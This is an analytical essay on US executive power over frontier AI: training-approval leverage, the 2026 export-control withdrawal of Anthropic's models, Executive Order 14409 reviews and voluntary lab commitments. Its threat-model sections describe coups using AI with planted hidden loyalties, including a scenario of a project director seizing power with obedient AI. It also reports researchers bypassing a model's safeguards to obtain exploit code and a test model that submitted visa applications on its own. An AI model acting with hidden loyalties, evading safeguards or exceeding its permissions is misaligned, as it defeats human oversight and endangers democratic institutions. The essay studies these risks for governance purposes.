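Approval power most directly affects who can use the newest AI systems. The executive could let one developer train new models and hold the others back. It could also forbid all developers to release their best models but ask for access itself. Judges, legislators, journalists and opposition parties would then have to use older systems while the president's lawyers and strategists used newer ones. An abuse would be hard to recognize because either decision could have an honest reason. For example, a model that finds security flaws in software is dangerous in the wrong hands.

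Davidson is less sure that better AI would be enough without loyal AI in the army and government. He thinks a head of state would most likely use the better AI to work out how to get loyal systems deployed in both. He also describes an alternative in which automated factories quickly produce enough advanced weapons to defeat the regular forces, but concedes that this depends on more "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could do.

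### What a delay to rivals is worth

The size of the lead an approver could create depends on how long it holds a developer back and how quickly capabilities grow. Suppose two developers are level in a relevant capability that doubles every T months at both. If the executive stops one of them for d months, its capability stays the same while the other's grows by a factor of 2^(d/T), so the other is ahead by that factor when the hold ends.

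| Length of the hold | Lead if capability doubles every 3 months | Lead if capability doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.26 times | 1.12 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2 times |

If the rival then improves at its old rate, the ratio stays the same. Six one-month holds, each perhaps too short to be worth a lawsuit, have the same effect as one six-month hold. The lead could keep growing after the hold ended if the favored project used its better AI to speed up its research. But the calculation also assumes that the rival makes no progress during the hold. Researchers waiting for permission to train a large model could continue with small experiments and make up some of the lost ground later.

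A doubling time of three months has some empirical support. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research problems. In every test, the same separate coding model ran the experiments on a single advanced chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and their best attempt at each problem was the standard.

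Efficiency was measured by the computing time needed to reach a given score, so a model that matches the expert in half the time has an efficiency of two. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an efficiency of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, efficiency has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The confidence interval for the recent doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5.0 months, so a six-month hold could give a lead of anywhere from about 2.3 to 11.5 times. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing the models used. By that measure, performance has doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so a six-month hold would give a lead of only 1.33 times.

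TasteVal also covers only part of research. The models were given the problems, so they did not have to decide which were worth solving, and the scoring was quick and reliable. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small to rule out chance. They also had an AI system label 540 of the models' official submissions, and it found none with a component new to the research literature.

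*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested another part of research judgment by asking models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the preferences of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing. None of these results concern political strategy or weapons design, so a fourfold lead in experimental efficiency does not imply an equal lead in the ability to seize power.

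The calculation applies only if the executive holds back a rival's training and the experiments that lead to it. If the executive holds back only the release, the rival can keep training, so the two developers would stay roughly level.

A hold on release would instead give insiders more capable AI than the public has. Suppose the public gets every model six months late and capability doubles every three months. People inside the companies, and any officials with access, would then have systems four times as capable as those available to everyone else. An executive that wanted an advantage over its domestic opponents might therefore not need power over training, as long as it could use the models it kept off the market.

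### Sudden seizure and gradual erosion

An executive with loyal military AI could overturn a constitution quickly, though perhaps with little violence. Davidson expects a president in that position to use no more force than necessary, because it helps if the public still sees the government as legitimate. The president would increasingly ignore court rulings and other limits. If protesters filled the streets, drones would remove them, which human soldiers might have refused to do. Each time nobody managed to stop these actions, it would become clearer that the president was in charge.

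Rose Hadshar, who wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* with Davidson and Finnveden, thinks democracy could also lose its meaning without such a confrontation. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she described a future United States that still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidates compete on state handouts, and voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what the public believes.

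Hadshar expects three processes to reinforce each other: some people deliberately try to gain power, most others lose their economic leverage because AI can do any work they might threaten to withhold, and the public finds it harder to understand what is happening. She is particularly concerned about how journalists and supreme court judges will get their information. She expects events to move so fast that both will have to rely on AI to decide what deserves their attention.

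Her story is mainly about companies, so it only partly supports a warning about presidents. The executive would benefit in the same way only if companies did what it wanted, and approval power gives them a reason to. A developer waiting for permission to train its next model may make its chatbot a little kinder to the president without being ordered to. A court can strike down a written condition on an approval, but it has little to review when a company acts on its own guess about what the president wants.

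Gradual erosion needs fewer new machines than a sudden seizure, each step may look lawful, and opponents have no obvious moment to resist. But it depends on further progress in AI. Hadshar said that if AI had stopped improving at the time of the interview, she would have worried about moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in history, but not about extreme concentration.

How long such a regime lasted would depend partly on whether it had foreign rivals. Hadshar pointed out that foreign armies conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems. A state that dominated the whole world would have no such rivals. Several dominant states might also use AI to enforce a permanent agreement to divide resources between them, though she does not know whether this will be technically possible. An executive that had entrenched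 itself in only one country, with comparable foreign rivals, would still face the pressures that ended earlier dictatorships.

### How likely an AI-enabled coup is

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, a figure he called "very made up" and gave without a time frame. He considered some of the conditions for a coup fairly likely, including that very few companies will develop superintelligent AI and that the government could gain a lot of control over its use if it tried. He was less sure about two other conditions: that a powerful person would decide to do something egregious, such as planting a hidden loyalty, and that the plan would work technically.

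He put each of these steps at roughly 40%. Multiplying them gives 16%, which he treated as in the range of 10%. He wondered whether the figure should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the executive, and the two probabilities might add.

The two doubtful steps apply more to a company's chief executive than to a president, who could pursue loyal AI openly. The estimate also covers every route to a coup, so it does not measure how much a president's power to approve training runs adds to the risk. It does show that someone who has studied the risk closely takes it seriously.

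### Catching up, building machines and refusing orders

The spread of AI capabilities is one reason to doubt the whole argument. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year, so groups with less money can often match a frontier model one or two years later. In Epoch AI's data, the most expensive models trained after 2020 came from more than twenty organizations, compared with four between 2000 and 2020. Thieves may also copy a model's weights, and an American approver has no direct authority over foreign developers who publish theirs.

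Even a short lead may be enough to entrench a government if progress becomes very fast. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years did at recent rates. In that case, a competitor four months behind would be very far behind. Access to good AI also cannot make up for a lack of official power. For example, an opposition party with an excellent model still cannot install it on the army's robots. The objection that a short lead matters little is much stronger if progress stays closer to the 14.6-month doubling time that Jaffe and Sherburn found for final results, because a few months' delay then changes little.

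Physical limits are a bigger obstacle to a sudden seizure of power, because drones and robots are harder to copy than software. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced. But they accept that robots need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

Davidson also expects real militaries to use hundreds of different AI systems to control different equipment. It may be very hard to ensure that all of them serve one person. An attacker would need only some of them if the others stayed inactive, but would still have to know in advance which ones would obey. These limits matter less for gradual erosion, because surveillance, censorship and the targeting of political opponents mostly need computers and an existing police force.

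Soldiers, judges, civil servants and the staff of AI companies could refuse to help a government entrench itself. American soldiers are strongly committed to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, so Davidson thinks a president would find it very hard to get their active help in an executive coup today. Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from an extreme concentration of power, which gives people a strong shared reason to prevent it.

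However, refusal works only as long as the ruler needs the people who refuse. The danger is greatest if the government automates its army and civil service before anyone settles whom the machines should obey. Davidson and colleagues expect less scrutiny during a war, a pandemic or political instability, when a leader can claim that there is no time for it. People would resist most effectively before the machines were in place, but at that stage a president could still describe each purchase as ordinary modernization. The possibility of refusal therefore makes entrenchment unlikely while people hold the key positions, but it offers much less protection once AI has replaced them.

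### The danger from company leaders

Chief executives might misuse control over AI just as presidents might, and they already have it. A company has exclusive access to its own unreleased models by default, and Davidson sees few effective checks on the executives in charge. He cites Elon Musk, who altered the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote political views he liked.

Davidson knows of no arms manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own weapons. He thinks this is partly because soldiers operate the weapons and partly because many suppliers would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and a concentrated AI industry could leave only one or two suppliers. Rich American fruit companies have helped overthrow governments in much poorer countries, but he considers such cases rare.

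The company's main difficulty is keeping customers, auditors and most employees from learning that its military AI would obey the company. Someone might discover this hidden loyalty years later with a better test, if the old weights or training records still existed. Armed forces already look for foreign sabotage in their equipment and might find a domestic plot the same way.

Filan suggested another deterrent, which is that a leader who can create an AI that deceives everyone else has reason to fear that it is deceiving him too. Davidson was not convinced, because the company might have much better tests than outsiders. But he agreed that a leader who took this fear seriously would hesitate to deploy the system throughout the army.

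Davidson compares the danger from a company with the danger from a head of state and sees considerations on both sides. A company already has the best AI but has to hide any loyalty it builds in, while a head of state can demand loyalty openly but would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get exclusive access. Approval power over training is one such intervention, so it could give a president exclusive access, the main thing a president lacks. This is the best reason to treat approval power differently from other kinds of regulation.

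Leaving the decision to companies is also risky. Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies may make a company coup less likely but abuse by the government more likely. Attempts to stop companies from abusing their power can weaken them as a check on the state. For example, a well-meaning company might secretly build in a way to deactivate its systems if the government tried to seize power with them, and an audit for hidden loyalties would prevent the company from doing so. Davidson thinks the existing protections against both dangers are so poor that well-designed regulation of several competing projects would be an improvement. He therefore would not leave the companies alone just because a president might misuse the power to regulate them.

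The people who run AI development would still pose a threat if the state took it over. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, the US government merges frontier development into a single project and gives its director very broad authority. The director replaces the researchers with AI that obeys only him and has it plant hidden loyalties in the systems the military buys. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

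## Export controls as a means of withdrawing a model

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a frontier developer, to keep foreigners from using its best models, the new Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both off for everyone. No statute let the executive grant or refuse licenses for AI models, so the department used export law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign powers.

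### From release to withdrawal and back

Anthropic released the two models on Tuesday, June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and went to the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners to defend computer systems against attack.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an individual license before giving either model to any "foreign person," anywhere in the world, "until further notice." Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

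In theory, Americans could have kept using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that night. Corporate customers would have had the same difficulty. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that an American company's duties could extend to foreign staff and contractors who accessed a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated agent.

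Anthropic's technical staff then met with officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick restored access to Mythos for more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He listed them in an annex to a second letter and exempted their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and kept the controls on Fable. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable went back on sale the next day.

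### Two accounts of the safeguard failure

The dispute began with researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. They got around Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concerns to the White House, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

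David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein summarizes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks considered the failure grave and compared what it unlocked to a working cyber weapon. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had used export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

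Anthropic called the failure narrow. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them without any bypass, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence. After more testing, Anthropic reported that every model it tried, including several much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

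Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic's account is more detailed, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it against the other models. The government published no technical evidence. Officials could still reasonably have worried that a bypass with trivial results might lead someone to a more harmful one, since the model behind Fable was exceptionally good at hacking. But that worry would also apply to other developers' strong models, and Rozenshtein notes reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on them.

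Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, lists two other possible motives in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Anthropic had reportedly shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission, and it was already fighting the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The public evidence is not enough to establish which motive mattered most. Officials could have sent Anthropic the same letter out of sincere concern for security or to retaliate against the company.

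### How a letter can bind one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive require licenses for exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually imposes new restrictions by publishing rules that bind everyone in the same position.

In an "is informed" letter, BIS confidentially tells a particular company that it now needs a license for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that the Anthropic case was the first in which the government enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

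According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick relied on two provisions. One regulates military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick wrote that he feared military-intelligence users in those countries would get hold of the models, but he did not explain what those users could do with them. He also did not limit the order to those countries, so it applied to Canadians as well as Russians.

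The other provision allows "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it before. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same part of the statute and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

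The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. When a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in San Francisco shows a controlled design to a French colleague on a work visa, that counts as an export to France. The rule doesn't apply to releases to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

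Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told Jordan Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had exempted most of its emerging-technology controls from the deemed export rule because of the likely effect on American businesses.

### Whether a reply from a model is an export

Export controls suit model weights fairly well, because people can copy weights and take them abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of some closed models to the control list through BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Developers would have needed a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations to any country, and BIS would have reviewed applications with a presumption of denial, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced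 Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule. It did not formally remove the category for weights until November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Lutnick's department had therefore already abandoned the rule best suited to AI models when he wrote to Anthropic.

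That rule would not have covered most of Fable's users anyway, because they never receive the weights. They send questions to a server, which runs the model and returns answers. The order could lawfully apply to these users only if this exchange counts as an export.

BIS's past positions suggest that it does not. Harvard Law Review's essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed export rule explicitly excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. Congress seems to have seen a gap as well. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners'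 remote use of controlled technology.

One reply to this concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of what a model can do, remote users may be getting something close to the technology itself. But this argument is about bulk collection, so it gives little reason to treat one answer to one lawyer in Toronto as an export. Limits on suspicious volumes of questions would also address distillation more directly than an export control would.

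Rozenshtein raises the stronger possibility that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, which arguably covers an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks. The controls could then apply whether or not the user has received the model, because the user has clearly received the answer.

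This theory supports controlling dangerous answers. To justify a ban on every answer, the Commerce Department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's order also named the two models but did not identify any type of answer or any controlled item that the answers might help to make. The order therefore had a plausible basis as applied to employees who handled the weights, but a weak one as applied to the public.

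In November, the Commerce Department took a more conventional approach to regulating remote access to advanced chips. Its new rule requires exporters to get a license before sending chips to a data center that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China. The rule restricts shipments of hardware, so the department did not have to treat remote use itself as an export.

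### How far the power reaches into successor training

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the government's restrictions around the time of release do little to slow frontier development. The part of the order that affected customers also did little to slow it, because Anthropic's American staff could lawfully keep using both models.

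The order's restrictions on foreign employees went further. Froman points out that some of the people who created and maintain these models are foreign nationals. Under the order, they needed a license to use the models, and those who worked directly on the weights could not lawfully continue. Rozenshtein adds that such a control might exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the flaw. Lutnick did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff until two weeks after the first letter.

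The Commerce Department could try to go further by controlling the weights of a model that a company was still training. Each checkpoint would then be controlled technology, and any researcher who handled one would need a license unless they were a citizen or permanent resident. Officials could approve some applications quickly, leave others pending, or attach conditions. The damage would depend on how many essential researchers needed licenses and how easily colleagues could take over their work. The control would also affect a developer that planned to train in a data center abroad, because the weights would have to leave the country.

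But export law applies only when something goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. If US persons train a model on chips in the United States and keep the weights there, they export nothing and need no license. (The "in-country" transfers that Lutnick mentioned are transfers within a foreign country.) The department could make such a training run slower and more expensive by keeping foreign colleagues off it, but could not forbid it.

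The executive could, however, bargain for some of what the statute does not provide. According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

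Anthropic's list of commitments includes giving the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Anthropic also promised staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for the testers' research. These commitments don't let officials decide whether a training run may start. But a company that has lost its main product overnight has good reason to ask what officials think before it spends heavily on the next one. The Center for American Progress calls the result an emerging system of de facto licensing, in which developers need the government's consent in practice though no law requires a license.

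### Speed, standards, publicity and review

Speed is the best argument for this power. Fable was unavailable within hours of the letter. If the failure had been as dangerous as Sacks believed, a process that took months would have been useless. The government could also reverse itself quickly, as a Commerce Department spokesman pointed out after the partial return. But the order was also crude, and allied governments and companies lost a tool they used to find weaknesses in their own systems. The European Union, which had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos, lost it within days of receiving Anthropic's offer.

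Lutnick gave no standard that other developers could have used to tell whether their models might be restricted. The four House members asked him what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, what would persuade him to lift the restriction, and who would decide. When he allowed Mythos to return, he wrote only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. The 10^26 threshold in the abandoned rule was a rough measure of danger, but any developer could have worked out whether it applied to their model.

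Secrecy made it harder to judge his reasons. The public learned of the order because Anthropic announced it and journalists obtained copies of the letter. Anthropic had little choice but to announce it, since its customers would have noticed that Fable was gone. A similar letter about a model still in training could remain secret for much longer, especially if the company wanted to stay on good terms with the department. Outsiders would then see at most a delayed launch.

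No court ever ruled on the order. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The company had lost the tool at the center of its software development, and its filing called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential," according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

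The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption." The executive had withdrawn a model worldwide and obtained promises about future ones before any judge considered whether the order was lawful. If the executive sends another such letter, the recipient will have no precedent to rely on and will have to choose between a slow lawsuit and a quick settlement with the officials who wrote it.

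## Classified tests and unpublished rules for reviewing models

On June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set up a milder way for officials to examine new models. The order invites developers to show the government their models before release but explicitly gives officials no power to require this. By August, officials were nonetheless influencing who could use new models and when, and the White House had no plans to publish its rules for reviewing them.

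### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Section 3 contains the review scheme, which Trump gave a group of agencies 60 days to build. The group includes the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

Section 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The director of the NSA makes this determination after consulting other officials. The wording could mean that the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model, or both. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company is not guaranteed to learn why its model passed the threshold.

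These tests measure skill at attacking and defending computer systems. AI research draws on some of the same skills, since both need strong programming, but a model could greatly speed up work on its successor and still be too weak at hacking to meet the tests' threshold. A review aimed at self-improvement would need other tests, such as the experiment-design problems in TasteVal.

Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation, so it could submit a checkpoint in the middle of a training run. No clause requires a developer to ask, or to stop training while it waits for the answer. If a company does submit a model early, officials learn about it months before the public does and have time to consider using their other powers.

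A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." The 30 days end when the partners get access, though news reports often describe them as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer. During all this time, the developer's own staff can use the model to build the next one.

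The developer and the government also "collaborate" to select the trusted partners, whose early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere in the order, Trump tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order contains no criteria for rejecting a candidate and no procedure for settling disagreements between the developer and officials.

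Under section 3(c), the scheme cannot be read to authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models, so officials cannot rely on section 3 to forbid a training run. But this disclaimer applies only to section 3. Section 5(a) preserves every power a department already has by law, so Commerce Secretary Lutnick could use export law ten days later without violating the order.

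Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that a party could enforce against the government. Presidents routinely include this clause in executive orders. So a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept its model for 60 days or rejected all the partners it proposed. It would have to claim that they had violated a statute or a constitutional right.

Before the order, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency either. The order added a central role for the NSA, a secret threshold and a role for officials in choosing early users. According to the briefing, the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major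 developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short.

### How officials came to influence releases

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone. Instead, on June 26, two weeks after Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, it offered a preview to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and Sam Altman called it "bad news." According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch. The model came out the next day, 13 days after the preview, although no law had required OpenAI to wait for permission. Officials were already deciding on releases before the agencies had finished the framework for those decisions.

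On July 17, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which organizations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the companies had chosen for themselves until then. Anthropic controlled access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. Both partner lists now reportedly needed government approval. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

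CNBC's sources were anonymous, and other outlets that carried the story relied on them. Those outlets also differ on how far the change had gone. Constantin describes control that officials already had, while Quartz (2026) reported that the administration was "moving to take control" through a new program, Gold Eagle, which would create a central body to decide on partners. OpenAI's account of the GPT-5.6 launch is better evidence. It confirms that the government asked for a limited launch and saw the list of partners, but it does not confirm that officials chose them.

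Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse. Trump's June order sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, but gives it no role in deciding who may use a model. If Gold Eagle is the same body, its job has grown well beyond what the order set out.

On August 4 the White House went over a draft of the voluntary framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. It did not plan to publish the framework, Forlini was told (*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Only companies that might take part would know the details. Chris McGuire, the former official who had commented on the June export controls, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that companies at the meeting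 had agreed to the arrangement. On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). It was still unpublished on October 13, when Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress asked which models it covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

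### Whether this amounts to licensing

An article at Just Security argues that the executive could not have required permits without a new statute or an existing one, which the order does not invoke, and that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to do so. A voluntary scheme avoids this problem because a request that a company has accepted is much harder to challenge in court than a requirement.

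A company may accept a review because refusing is risky. Suppose a developer can either wait up to 30 days for a review or launch at once and risk an order like the one against Fable. Fable was off the market for about two and a half weeks, less than the longest review, but a company can plan around a review. A sudden withdrawal interrupts customers who already depend on the model, and nobody knows at the start how long it will last. A developer might therefore prefer to wait even if it considered such an order fairly unlikely.

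Conner argues that the government now functions as a licensing authority, because it sets the standards models must meet, decides who gets them early and controls when the public can have them. His organization, a liberal advocacy group, is a fierce critic of Trump, but he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He sees the June controls as an implicit threat to every other developer.

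The evidence for the threat is suggestive but not conclusive, since no developer is publicly known to have refused a review and suffered for it. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved Fable before its release. If so, taking part in the review did not protect the company. In this respect the arrangement is worse for a company than a formal licence, which normally comes with published conditions and some protection against sudden withdrawal.

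"De facto licensing" fairly describes how OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The term does not apply to training, since no report from the summer of 2026 describes a developer asking for permission to start a training run.

### The Joint Commitment and the Super Intelligence Force

In September the White House turned to what companies do while they train a model. Six companies signed the September 29 accord on "super intelligence," also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

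Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight that the companies promised. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, looking for risks such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

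This comes closer to successor training than anything in the June order, but the companies still make the decisions, including whether to continue a run if monitoring reveals a dangerous ability halfway through. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the announcement included no enforcement mechanism and that Trump called the promises "morally binding." Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the move toward self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Open Magazine reported that the administration was considering whether to turn the promises into law or regulation, but Duball reported that Trump still opposed federal legislation.

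On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. It is chaired by Jay Clayton, who oversees the US intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. That period ends on February 12, 2027.

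*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at the October meeting the members commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for developers to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that late reports and inadequate corrections would "not be tolerated," but did not name a penalty.

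A reporting system could reduce the government's ignorance of what happens inside a developer, which is one of the main obstacles to any approval system. It would also give the intelligence chief and his colleagues information about several competing companies that no court, legislator or rival has. The force would still depend on the companies to notice incidents and report them honestly.

On December 3 the companies agreed to dates for their September promises, with SpaceX replacing xAI on the list. By December 31, each is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for the controls and should "aim" to convene its board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors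 have no deadline. Anthropic plans to begin pretraining its next model in January, so it could start before its standards are due and before an auditor has examined anything.

### What secrecy law can reach

Officials can easily classify the NSA's tests because the government writes them. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it, or if someone produces it for the government. They may not classify information to hide violations of the law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. The NSA's questions, scores and threshold can meet these conditions, but a training method that a company develops with its own money generally does not, even if publishing it would be dangerous.

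Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the start, even if a private citizen works it out without government help. Congress has passed no such law for AI.

When a company works with the government, more of its work can become classified. If the NSA tells a developer's engineers how their model broke into a test network, the engineers may be unable to tell colleagues who lack security clearances, including those who could fix the problem. If a company trains a model on classified documents under a contract, officials may treat the weights as classified too, because the model could reproduce what it learned. In a single national project, researchers would do all their work for the government, so officials could classify the methods for building a successor as well as the model itself.

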